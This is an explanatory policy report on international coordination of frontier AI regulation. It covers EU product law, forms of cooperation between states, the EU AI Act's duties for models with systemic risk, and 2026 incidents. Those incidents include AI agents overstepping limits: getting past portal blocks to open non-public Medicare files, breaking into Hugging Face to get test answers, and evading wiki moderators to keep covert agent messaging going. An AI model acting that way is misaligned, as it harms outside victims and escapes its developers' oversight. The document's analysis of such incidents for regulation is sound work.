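# International coordination on frontier AI regulation and the new duties it may place on developers

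## Frontier models, emergent risks and how product safety law works

In international coordination on frontier AI regulation, governments exchange information about the most capable AI models, agree on how to test them, and align the duties they place on the companies that build them. Most of those companies work in the United States or China, which produced 64.5% and 24.2% of the notable AI models of 2024, according to figures reproduced in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with over 100 expert contributors. People use the models almost everywhere, but the law that binds a developer is national or, in the European Union, regional. As a result, according to the report, harm may occur in a country other than the one where the developer built the system, firms may relocate to avoid stricter rules, and incompatible national standards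 may split markets. The report also describes drawbacks of coordination, including slow negotiations and less room for a country to try out its own rules.

Governments that want to regulate frontier models can draw on product safety law, which has dealt with dangerous goods for decades, and on several established ways for states to work together. How well product safety law fits these models depends on how they acquire their abilities.

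### Frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code, summarising a contract or answering a chemistry question. A model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. Legislators need something they can count, so they usually identify frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. A compute threshold is the number above which legal duties begin. In the EU's AI Act, it is 10^25 FLOP. Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a count of training operations leaves out.

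Engineers who write ordinary software specify what the program should do, whereas developers of a frontier model train a neural network, a very large set of connected processing nodes, on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. Whenever the network makes an error, which for a language model usually means a wrong guess at the next word, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, called "weights". This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Developers never enter a list of capabilities, which instead form in the weights because they help to reduce errors or earn rewards.

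Developers have to rely on testing to find out what a model can do, and testing does not always settle the question. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Examining a model's weights is no easier, because what the model has learned is spread across billions or trillions of numbers, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a given output. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. This is partly because models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

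### Emergent risk

An emergent risk is a danger from capabilities or behaviour that the developer did not specify and may discover only during training, testing or use. The similar phrase "emerging risks" is broader. Bengio and colleagues use it for all risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, whatever their cause. The phrase was in use by 2023, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues. Its 24 authors included people affiliated with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

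Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that illustrates the narrower term. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. This unintentionally made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models.

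An emergent capability is different from a defect. An inspector can identify a cracked guard on a machine by comparing it with the design drawing, and if the drawing itself is bad, an engineer can say which part should have been different. There is no such drawing of a model's capabilities, so a model may have an unwelcome ability even when the training procedure worked exactly as designed. Misuse is different again because it begins with a person who wants to do harm. An emergent capability and misuse can both be involved in the same event. For example, a model might turn out to have an emergent ability to find software vulnerabilities, which a criminal group then misuses to break into a hospital's computer systems.

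Researchers disagree about how many of large models' abilities are "emergent". Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022 for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and so can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a test accepts a five-digit answer only if every digit is right, and a model independently gets each digit right with probability *p*. Its score is then *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 8% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a sudden jump. If the test gave credit for each correct digit, the improvement would be much less surprising.

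This is a good objection to the idea that capabilities appear suddenly, but it is less reassuring about the danger. An attacker who needs all twenty steps to work will fail if only nineteen do, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. Forecasters also have to work out which skill to measure before they can follow the smooth curve. Regulators do not need to take a side. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will appear when they train a new model, and that alone makes regulation difficult.

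### Product safety law, followed through one machine

The EU's rules for goods are a convenient model of product safety law because so many share one design. The European Parliament and Council's *Decision 768/2008/EC on a common framework for the marketing of products* (2008) is a template from which legislators take definitions, duties and procedures when they write a law for a particular sector. They may depart from it where a sector has different needs. Medicines and chemicals have their own legal systems, and medical devices follow an adapted version of the template. The European Commission's page *New legislative framework* now lists thirty laws that follow or build on the template, covering toys, lifts, pressure equipment, machinery and, since 2024, artificial intelligence.

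The Machinery Directive of 2006, for example, governs industrial lathes, machine tools that spin metal against a cutter. A 2023 regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027.

The manufacturer begins with the product's intended purpose. The European Commission's official commentary, *The 'Blue Guide' on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), defines this as the use described in the manufacturer's information, or the ordinary use that follows from the product's design and construction. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable uses, meaning those that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and the Machinery Directive adds foreseeable misuse. If a distributor rents out a professional machine tool to untrained consumers, the Commission does not hold the manufacturer responsible, although it also warns in the guide that tools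 for professionals may end up in other hands and that design and instructions must allow for this. These rules assume that someone can list, before the first sale, roughly what people will do with the product, as is possible for a lathe, which has few uses.

Legislators next set the essential requirements. Under Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's decision, they specify only the results a product must achieve and leave the technical means open, except where this is not possible or appropriate. For the lathe, one such result would be that moving parts do not injure the operator. Legislators can write such a requirement only for a hazard they already know about, and the hazards of metalworking have been known for a very long time.

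Harmonised standards help engineers make decisions that such a general requirement leaves open, such as how thick a guard should be. These are technical documents that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A manufacturer who follows them gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume the product meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may use other methods, but they then have to show that those methods are good enough. The Romanian outlet Gândul, in *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, puts the number of European standards at about 27,000, of which 3,650 are harmonised.

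Standards take an average of six years to develop, and the Commission has proposed changes that would cut this to four, The Brussels Times reported in *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. According to Gândul, companies may already have to obey a law whose technical details do not yet exist. As a fallback, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes a political deal of 9 June 2026 that lets the Commission adopt them without first asking the standards bodies, but only as a last resort and for 48 months. This system suits technologies that change slowly enough for a six-year-old standard to still be useful.

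Before a product such as a lathe is sold, a conformity assessment must show that it meets the legal requirements. The template offers several assessment procedures, called "modules", and legislators choose among them according to the type of product and the degree of risk, taking care not to impose a needlessly burdensome one. Depending on the sector, the assessor may be a public authority, the manufacturer or a "notified body", an independent organisation that a member state has notified to the Commission as competent. In a type examination, the notified body studies a specimen of the design. Later checks on production may cover every unit or only a statistical sample. Sampling makes sense because lathes of a given type are much alike, and a guard that holds on the test bench will also hold in the workshop.

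When the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, familiar from chargers and toys. The European Commission's slides on *The Blue Guide* (2024) explain that the marking is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product conforms to all the essential requirements, and that only the manufacturer may affix it. Many buyers mistake it for a government's seal of approval. Where several laws apply, the product must satisfy all of them before the marking is affixed. Goods for which the EU has no specifications may not carry the marking, according to *CE marking*, a page on the German federal administration's portal.

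The marking covers a product as it is when it first goes on the market. Ashton identifies this as a limit of the framework, which the Commission noticed because repaired and recycled goods may need to be reassessed later. A product that has been "substantially modified" after sale can count as new and need fresh assessment. *The new blue EU updates key Blue Guide to products laws* (2022), by the law firm Cooley, gives a change to the product's original performance, purpose or type as the first part of the test. A lathe is rarely altered that much, so the machine in the workshop is usually still the product that passed.

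After products go on sale, national market surveillance authorities check whether they comply with the rules, using methods that range from reviewing paperwork to laboratory testing. They check few products. Ashton reports 102 per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before, and quotes the Commission's verdict of "insufficient". Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 in 2022, because the number of parcels had grown so fast. When authorities examined toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces in 2025, they found that 55% broke the rules, and laboratory tests put the share of dangerous products at 84%. Authorities had chosen these goods because they were particularly risky, so the figures are not representative of the whole market. But they show how much a system with so few checks depends on manufacturers to assess their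 products honestly.

If a product proves dangerous, authorities can order its withdrawal, which stops units still in the supply chain, or its recall, which brings back units that buyers already have. A recall works only if someone can find the units, authorities can reach the company, and returning the product ends the danger. Nobody can recall an AI model whose weights the public has downloaded. Enforcement can fail even for ordinary goods. In an EU-wide check of online listings in 2025, dangerous products reappeared in six cases after a large platform had removed them. EU law already requires a responsible person or representative inside the Union, but Hospodářské noviny reported in *Konec jedovatých hraček?* that for parcels from Chinese marketplaces this person is often missing or exists only on paper.

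### Forms of coordination between states

The loosest form of cooperation between states is exchanging information. Through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products, a national authority shares what it has found so that others can look for the same product at home. The system's usefulness depends on the checks behind the alerts. Ashton reports 4,671 alerts in 2025, of which 2,006 concerned products from China.

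States can go further and share technical standards, so that engineers in different countries measure the same thing in the same way. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three bodies that write European standards, have members outside the EU, including the Turkish Standards Institute, which became a full member in 2012. A common standard specifies how to test a product, but each government still decides whether to require the test and whose results to accept.

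Mutual recognition deals with the last of these. One jurisdiction agrees to accept tests or certificates issued in another, so manufacturers don't have to pay for the same test twice. Under a 2006 decision, the EU recognises test reports and certificates from designated Turkish bodies. Turkey first had to adopt EU product law, including the rules on accreditation and market surveillance. Recognition can also lapse quickly. When EU product law ceased to apply to the United Kingdom on 1 January 2021, British bodies lost their status as notified bodies. Manufacturers who needed a certificate for new products had to get it from a body in the EU or transfer their files to one. The British laboratories and their staff had not changed, so acceptance had depended on a shared legal system as much as on competence.

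A political declaration is a joint statement of what governments intend to do, and it creates no legal duty. In 1975, thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act, promising among other things to respect existing borders and human rights. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration as a treaty. Ranking such a declaration above mutual recognition is debatable, since only a recognition agreement has legal force. But the declaration commits governments on a larger subject and puts their reputations at stake. Citizens' groups in the Soviet Union and elsewhere later cited the Helsinki text against their own governments.

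A binding treaty creates obligations under international law. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its parties to phase out the production and consumption of listed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It also restricts trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which reduced producers' incentive to move there.

The tightest form of coordination is a standing body with powers of inspection. Verification means checking that another party keeps a commitment without relying on its word, but treaties often leave this to the parties' own reports. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities to compare a state's records with the material there. It works under agreements that each state has signed and cannot punish anyone. When its board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it reports the case to the UN Security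 Council, where five governments hold a veto.

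## The 2026 agent incidents and why the risks cross borders

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had entered computer systems, including some in other countries, without permission. An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, such as opening web pages and running code, to reach a goal that a person has set. In the two best-documented cases, OpenAI was still testing the agents. The kind of product law described above deals mainly with goods that a manufacturer is putting on the market, so it barely covers a test that goes wrong inside the company.

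### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent the harmless-sounding task of researching public spending on medicine in Australia. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent tried to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The portal also blocked it from some information, but the agent found a way in and opened non-public files. The fullest account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

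The Medicare portal gives researchers aggregate figures. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, and that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and thought the agent's visits to three other government sites had been normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that by October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

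OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. Its staff found it while reviewing old training and testing runs, which the company began doing after the Hugging Face breach in July, and had recorded it by 12 August. They told nobody in Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, when OpenAI's security team emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.

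The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia opened the email after about 36 hours and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. That afternoon it informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September. The Australian government was therefore responsible for part of the delay, which a reporting duty on developers would not have removed. Services Australia, like OpenAI, also had an interest in keeping quiet. One of its officials wrote that he would ask the company to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement.

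Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. He told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of Australia's "extreme concern", as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. On 6 October Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the notice was late because OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. When the committee asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he said that staff had seen the matter as technical and had looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This admission is important because it means that Australia's knowledge of the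 breach may have depended on OpenAI's willingness to disclose it.

Australian authorities could shut the portal, search its logs and complain, but they could do very little to OpenAI. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. When reporters asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law, he did not answer directly.

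On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. It plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents "rapidly". Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that took no reasonable steps to prevent harm their models caused. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes these plans, and legislation is due in 2027. Australia would have to enforce the penalties against a company on another continent, but it has some leverage because AI companies want Australian customers and a relaxation of the country's copyright law.

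### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a platform where developers around the world share models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could attack computer systems, with its usual safety filters switched off so that the test would show the models' full ability. The models were not supposed to have direct access to the internet, but they obtained it, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they left notes for one another, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that drew on a later independent report.

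Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published a disclosure on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI (2026) named its own models on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is compatible with iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat. The two companies' first public descriptions of how the agents got in did not match.

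Here the developer and the victim were in the same country, and several authorities could in principle act. Hugging Face had filed its complaint, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. But the state office that receives reports under SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why that reading is plausible. Three of the law's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth requires, among other things, that a model deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. There was no comprehensive federal law to apply instead.

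Outsiders learned most of what they know from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups that OpenAI gave access. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. They had no legal right to see anything, so they had little power to insist on a broader review.

Foreign governments reacted quickly to the breach, even though both companies involved were American. The European Commission put questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice on the breach for Australian businesses and government bodies. At the time, neither the directorate nor OpenAI knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

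### Other breaches in 2026

Developers other than OpenAI had similar incidents. Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Mission Local adds that Meta's systems also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and that SB 53 covered none of these cases. All three developers are Californian, but the reports identify the victims only as outside companies or organisations, so it is hard to tell which other governments had a claim to be told.

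Another OpenAI case did cross a border. From May, the company's agents used pages on DseWiki, a German wiki, to leave one another messages. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, an agent posted a workaround on a backup page. Fortune (2026) reported that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI, which the researchers who uncovered the case took as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. The company discussed the case publicly only after Reuters reported it in September. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company said in its defence that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. That defence has some merit, but a company can notify a website's owner without an industry standard.

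### Five ways for harm to cross a border

All these breaches happened through agents acting online. Harm from frontier models can also reach another country through remote access, copied weights, misuse by someone abroad, and dependence on a shared supplier. Who can stop the harm depends on the channel, and so does what a government would want from an agreement.

An agent acting online can reach a server in Canberra about as easily as one in California. The developer can stop it if someone is monitoring it, but the government of the country where the server is located can only strengthen its own defences, and it now has less time to do so. In June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. The Australian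 Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) adds that assumptions about cyber risk can now go out of date in months. The developer also holds the records. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its logs for more, which no foreign authority could have done.

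People ordinarily use frontier models remotely, by sending questions from one country to computers in another. Customs officers have no shipment to open, and no distributor keeps stock that an inspector could sample. If an update makes a model's medical advice worse, the advice gets worse on the same day in every country where people use it. The developer can correct or withdraw the model everywhere just as quickly. A foreign regulator can ask the developer to do that or try to block the service in its own country.

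This remedy no longer works once a developer has published a model's weights or a thief has stolen them, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that countless open models are already available to download and that many come from overseas. California can do little about the foreign ones. But open weights also help defenders. Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. They finished it with an open-weight model on their own machines. A government that banned such models would take away a tool that its own hospitals and banks might need.

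Misuse from abroad can involve three countries at once. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to draft a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The model refused and the company banned the account, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. OpenAI then traced other activity connected to the same project. The developer was American, the user apparently Chinese and the target Japanese, so the people with the most reason to want the model to refuse had no say in the developer's safeguards. A ban also doesn't stop the user from trying another company's model.

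Dependence on a few suppliers is a different sort of problem because it can cause harm without an attack. Suppose ten banks in ten countries each use a separate model, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten banks are in trouble on the same day is 0.01^10, which is effectively zero. If all ten use the same model, it is 1%. Real failures are never quite independent, but sharing a model still makes simultaneous failure more likely. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security firm, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights on several continents. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, raised the dependence on a few AI suppliers in an August 2026 letter to the G20. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A financial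 regulator can tell its own banks to keep a fallback, but it cannot easily inspect the supplier and may not know how many foreign banks rely on the same one.

### Why states may choose lax rules

If each government passed good rules at home, those rules might together be enough to deal with harm that crosses borders, without international coordination. The argument that this will not happen rests on four premises.

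1. The state that hosts a developer gets most of the benefit of lax rules, in the form of investment, tax revenue and faster progress.
2. Part of the expected harm falls on other states.
3. Each state chooses its rules by weighing its own benefits against its own harms.
4. No authority above the states can make them do otherwise.

An example with two states, A and B, illustrates the conclusion. Strict rules bring a state no benefit and cause no harm. Lax rules give the state that adopts them a benefit of 3 but cause expected harm of 2 at home and 2 in the other state. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-fifty chance of damage worth 100 counts as 2. Each cell gives A's result first, then B's.

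| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A lax** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B is strict, A gets 0 from strict rules and 3 − 2 = 1 from lax ones. If B is lax, A loses 2 from B's choice whatever A does, so it gets −2 from strict rules and 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 from lax ones. Lax rules are better for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get −1, although each would have got 0 if both had been strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two governments can end up in it without being reckless or badly informed.

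The result depends on the harm at home being smaller than the benefit, which is 3. Suppose that harm is 4 instead of 2. If the other state is strict, a state now gets 3 − 4 = −1 from lax rules and 0 from strict ones. If the other state is lax, it gets 3 − 4 − 2 = −3 from lax rules and −2 from strict ones. Strict rules are better in both cases, so each state adopts them without any agreement.

If the harm at home is less than 1, the total harm from one state's lax rules is less than the benefit of 3, and an agreement to be strict would also leave both states worse off. With these figures, the case for a binding agreement therefore holds only when the harm at home is between 1 and 3. A government that believes the harm is 2 when it is really 4 will choose lax rules by mistake, and better information about incidents would be enough to change its mind, even without an agreement.

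States also deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each stays strict until it sees the other cheat, then turns lax for good. A state that cheats then gains 1 in the first year and loses 1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, its total gain from cheating is 1 − *d*/(1 − *d*), which is negative whenever *d* is above one half. A reasonably patient state would therefore keep its word even without a court to enforce it. This works only if each state can see what the other is doing, which is the purpose of verification. An incident channel like the one that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is much weaker than verification, but it could give governments some of the same information.

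The numbers are invented, and the incidents do not supply real ones. Albanese described the direct effects of the Medicare breach as minor. The cases support the second premise, since an Australian agency and the moderators of a German wiki dealt with the consequences of tests they had no part in. The third premise is too simple. OpenAI apologised in Sydney partly because it wants to keep doing business there, and governments also care about allies and reputation. These pressures narrow the gap between one state's interests and the interests of all, though they worked slowly in the Medicare case.

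### Objections

If most frontier developers are in one country, that country could regulate them on its own. The United States is the obvious candidate, since all the companies in the incidents above are American. A federal law that required developers to warn the victims of a breach would have covered the Medicare portal and the German wiki without an international agreement. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress from California, told Mission Local that the federal level was the better place to regulate. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, his colleague Greg Casar called for mandatory testing and incident disclosure, but also for international cooperation.

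The objection is right about what the United States could do, but the United States may have no reason to do it. If only A hosts developers, A still gains 1 from lax rules while B loses 2, so A has no reason of its own to change them. B could, however, offer A something worth 1.5, such as easier access to its market, in return for strict rules. A would then have 1.5 instead of 1, and B would lose 1.5 instead of 2. Such a bargain is still coordination, though simpler than mutual restraint, and it would leave out Chinese developers and any open-weight model from elsewhere.

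Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of warnings about AI catastrophe, regards the incidents as ordinary engineering failures. A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", and the portal was an old system that the government already had reason to retire. If poor containment caused the incidents, developers need to improve it, which any competent company should want to do anyway.

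OpenAI's own technical report does not go that far, concluding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A failure of alignment here means that the models pursued their goal in ways their developer did not intend. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had appeared in the company's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI has an interest in how the breach is explained, and an alignment failure may sound better than lax security. But foreign victims need to hear about a breach whatever caused it, so the diagnosis matters less for coordination than LeCun's objection suggests. Air accidents are often engineering failures, and the Chicago Convention on civil aviation still requires the country where one happens to notify the airline's country and the manufacturer's.

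The objection is stronger against the payoffs in the example. If containment took few resources, a state would gain little by letting developers neglect it, and the benefit of lax rules would be far below 3. OpenAI's experience suggests that containment does take resources. In July the company said it was tightening controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity", and by October it was using a low double-digit percentage of its computing power to make models behave as intended. A company that gives up research speed and computing power while its rivals do not may fall behind, and so may a country that requires its developers to do so.

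Common rules could also end useful experiments in regulation. Nobody knows yet what a good reporting duty looks like. California set a high threshold for reporting, and the Hugging Face breach fell below it. Australia can now write a different law in response, but it might have copied California's if the two had agreed on a common text in 2025. Arnold and Llerena expect the right scope to keep changing as governments learn which incidents provide new information, and they want regulators to have the power to adjust it.

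Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition is hard to meet with AI, because the damage from a state's failed experiment with light rules may appear in a Medicare portal on the other side of the world. Other governments also learn nothing from an experiment if its results aren't shared. It therefore makes sense for governments to agree first on notifying foreign victims and exchanging incident reports, and to let thresholds, penalties and testing rules differ for longer. Some of the legal basis already exists. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with countries outside the Union under a confidentiality agreement. Some American state laws, by contrast, restrict what a state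 may share from developers' assessments of their internal models, even with the federal government.

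## The European Union's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk

The American companies behind the 2026 breaches sell their models in Europe, so they have duties under the EU's AI Act. Those duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the duties cover a company's internal tests, where the best-documented breaches began.

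### How a product law acquired a chapter on models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a product law, similar to the rules for machinery. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. A system that ranked job applicants would count as "high-risk", and its maker would have to meet essential requirements, carry out a conformity assessment and affix the CE marking. Almost none of these obligations would apply to a spam filter.

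ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, did not fit the scheme because the model behind it could rank applicants, filter spam or do neither, depending on what a customer asked. If only the company that turned the model into a recruitment tool had duties, that company would be responsible for training data and weaknesses it could not inspect. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to place duties on the model's developer as well. France, Germany and Italy resisted in November and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral. In December 2023 the negotiators compromised on a separate chapter with short binding duties and a code of practice to supply the detail.

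The Act's chapter on models took effect on schedule, but its product-law part has moved more slowly. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Which models count

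In its overview of the duties, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

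Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP.

As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* floating-point operations (FLOP), where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold of 10^25. With half the data it would need 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and fall below the threshold, although better data could make it just as capable.

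The Act therefore allows corrections in both directions. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the argument must be based on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. If the Commission is not convinced, the model stays in the class. The Commission can also designate a model that its provider never reported or that falls below the threshold. The criteria include the number of users and access to tools, according to the European Commission. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. A provider that disagrees with such a designation can request a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

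Under the same article, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the test or after it learns that the model will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that companies reserve computing power long before they use it, so the deadline can pass before training has finished. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before it exists, which is unusual in a law about products.

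The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it outdated, but the July 2026 text still sets it at 10^25. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the frontier will cross it, and their providers will have to argue for an exception or accept the full duties.

### The four duties of Article 55

*Article 55* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places four further duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the model's development. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also protect the model and the hardware it runs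 on against cyberattack.

Article 55 does not specify which tests are sufficient, how much risk is acceptable, or how many days may pass before a delay is undue. For machinery, harmonised standards typically answer such questions. Until there is one for these models, providers may rely on a code of practice.

### The Code of Practice, followed through one model

Nine independent experts chaired the work on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out ten commitments for signatories. Suppose a signatory is planning a model that it expects to be unusually good at finding weaknesses in software.

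The company first writes a safety framework, its rules for managing risk. In it, the company states when it will run quick tests during training, which results would call for stronger safeguards, and who is responsible for each decision. It must also estimate when one of its models will reach a higher level of risk than any has so far, which gives the AI Office some warning. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, it reviews the framework every twelve months, or sooner if, for example, an incident or near miss suggests that it is inadequate.

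Next the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other risks, such as those to public mental health or to elections. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm might occur, then tests the model. Its testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could, and check whether the model deliberately does badly in tests. The Code (Samwald et al.) also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and "emergent properties". This is the Code's most direct response to emergent risk, though testers may still miss problems they did not think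 to look for.

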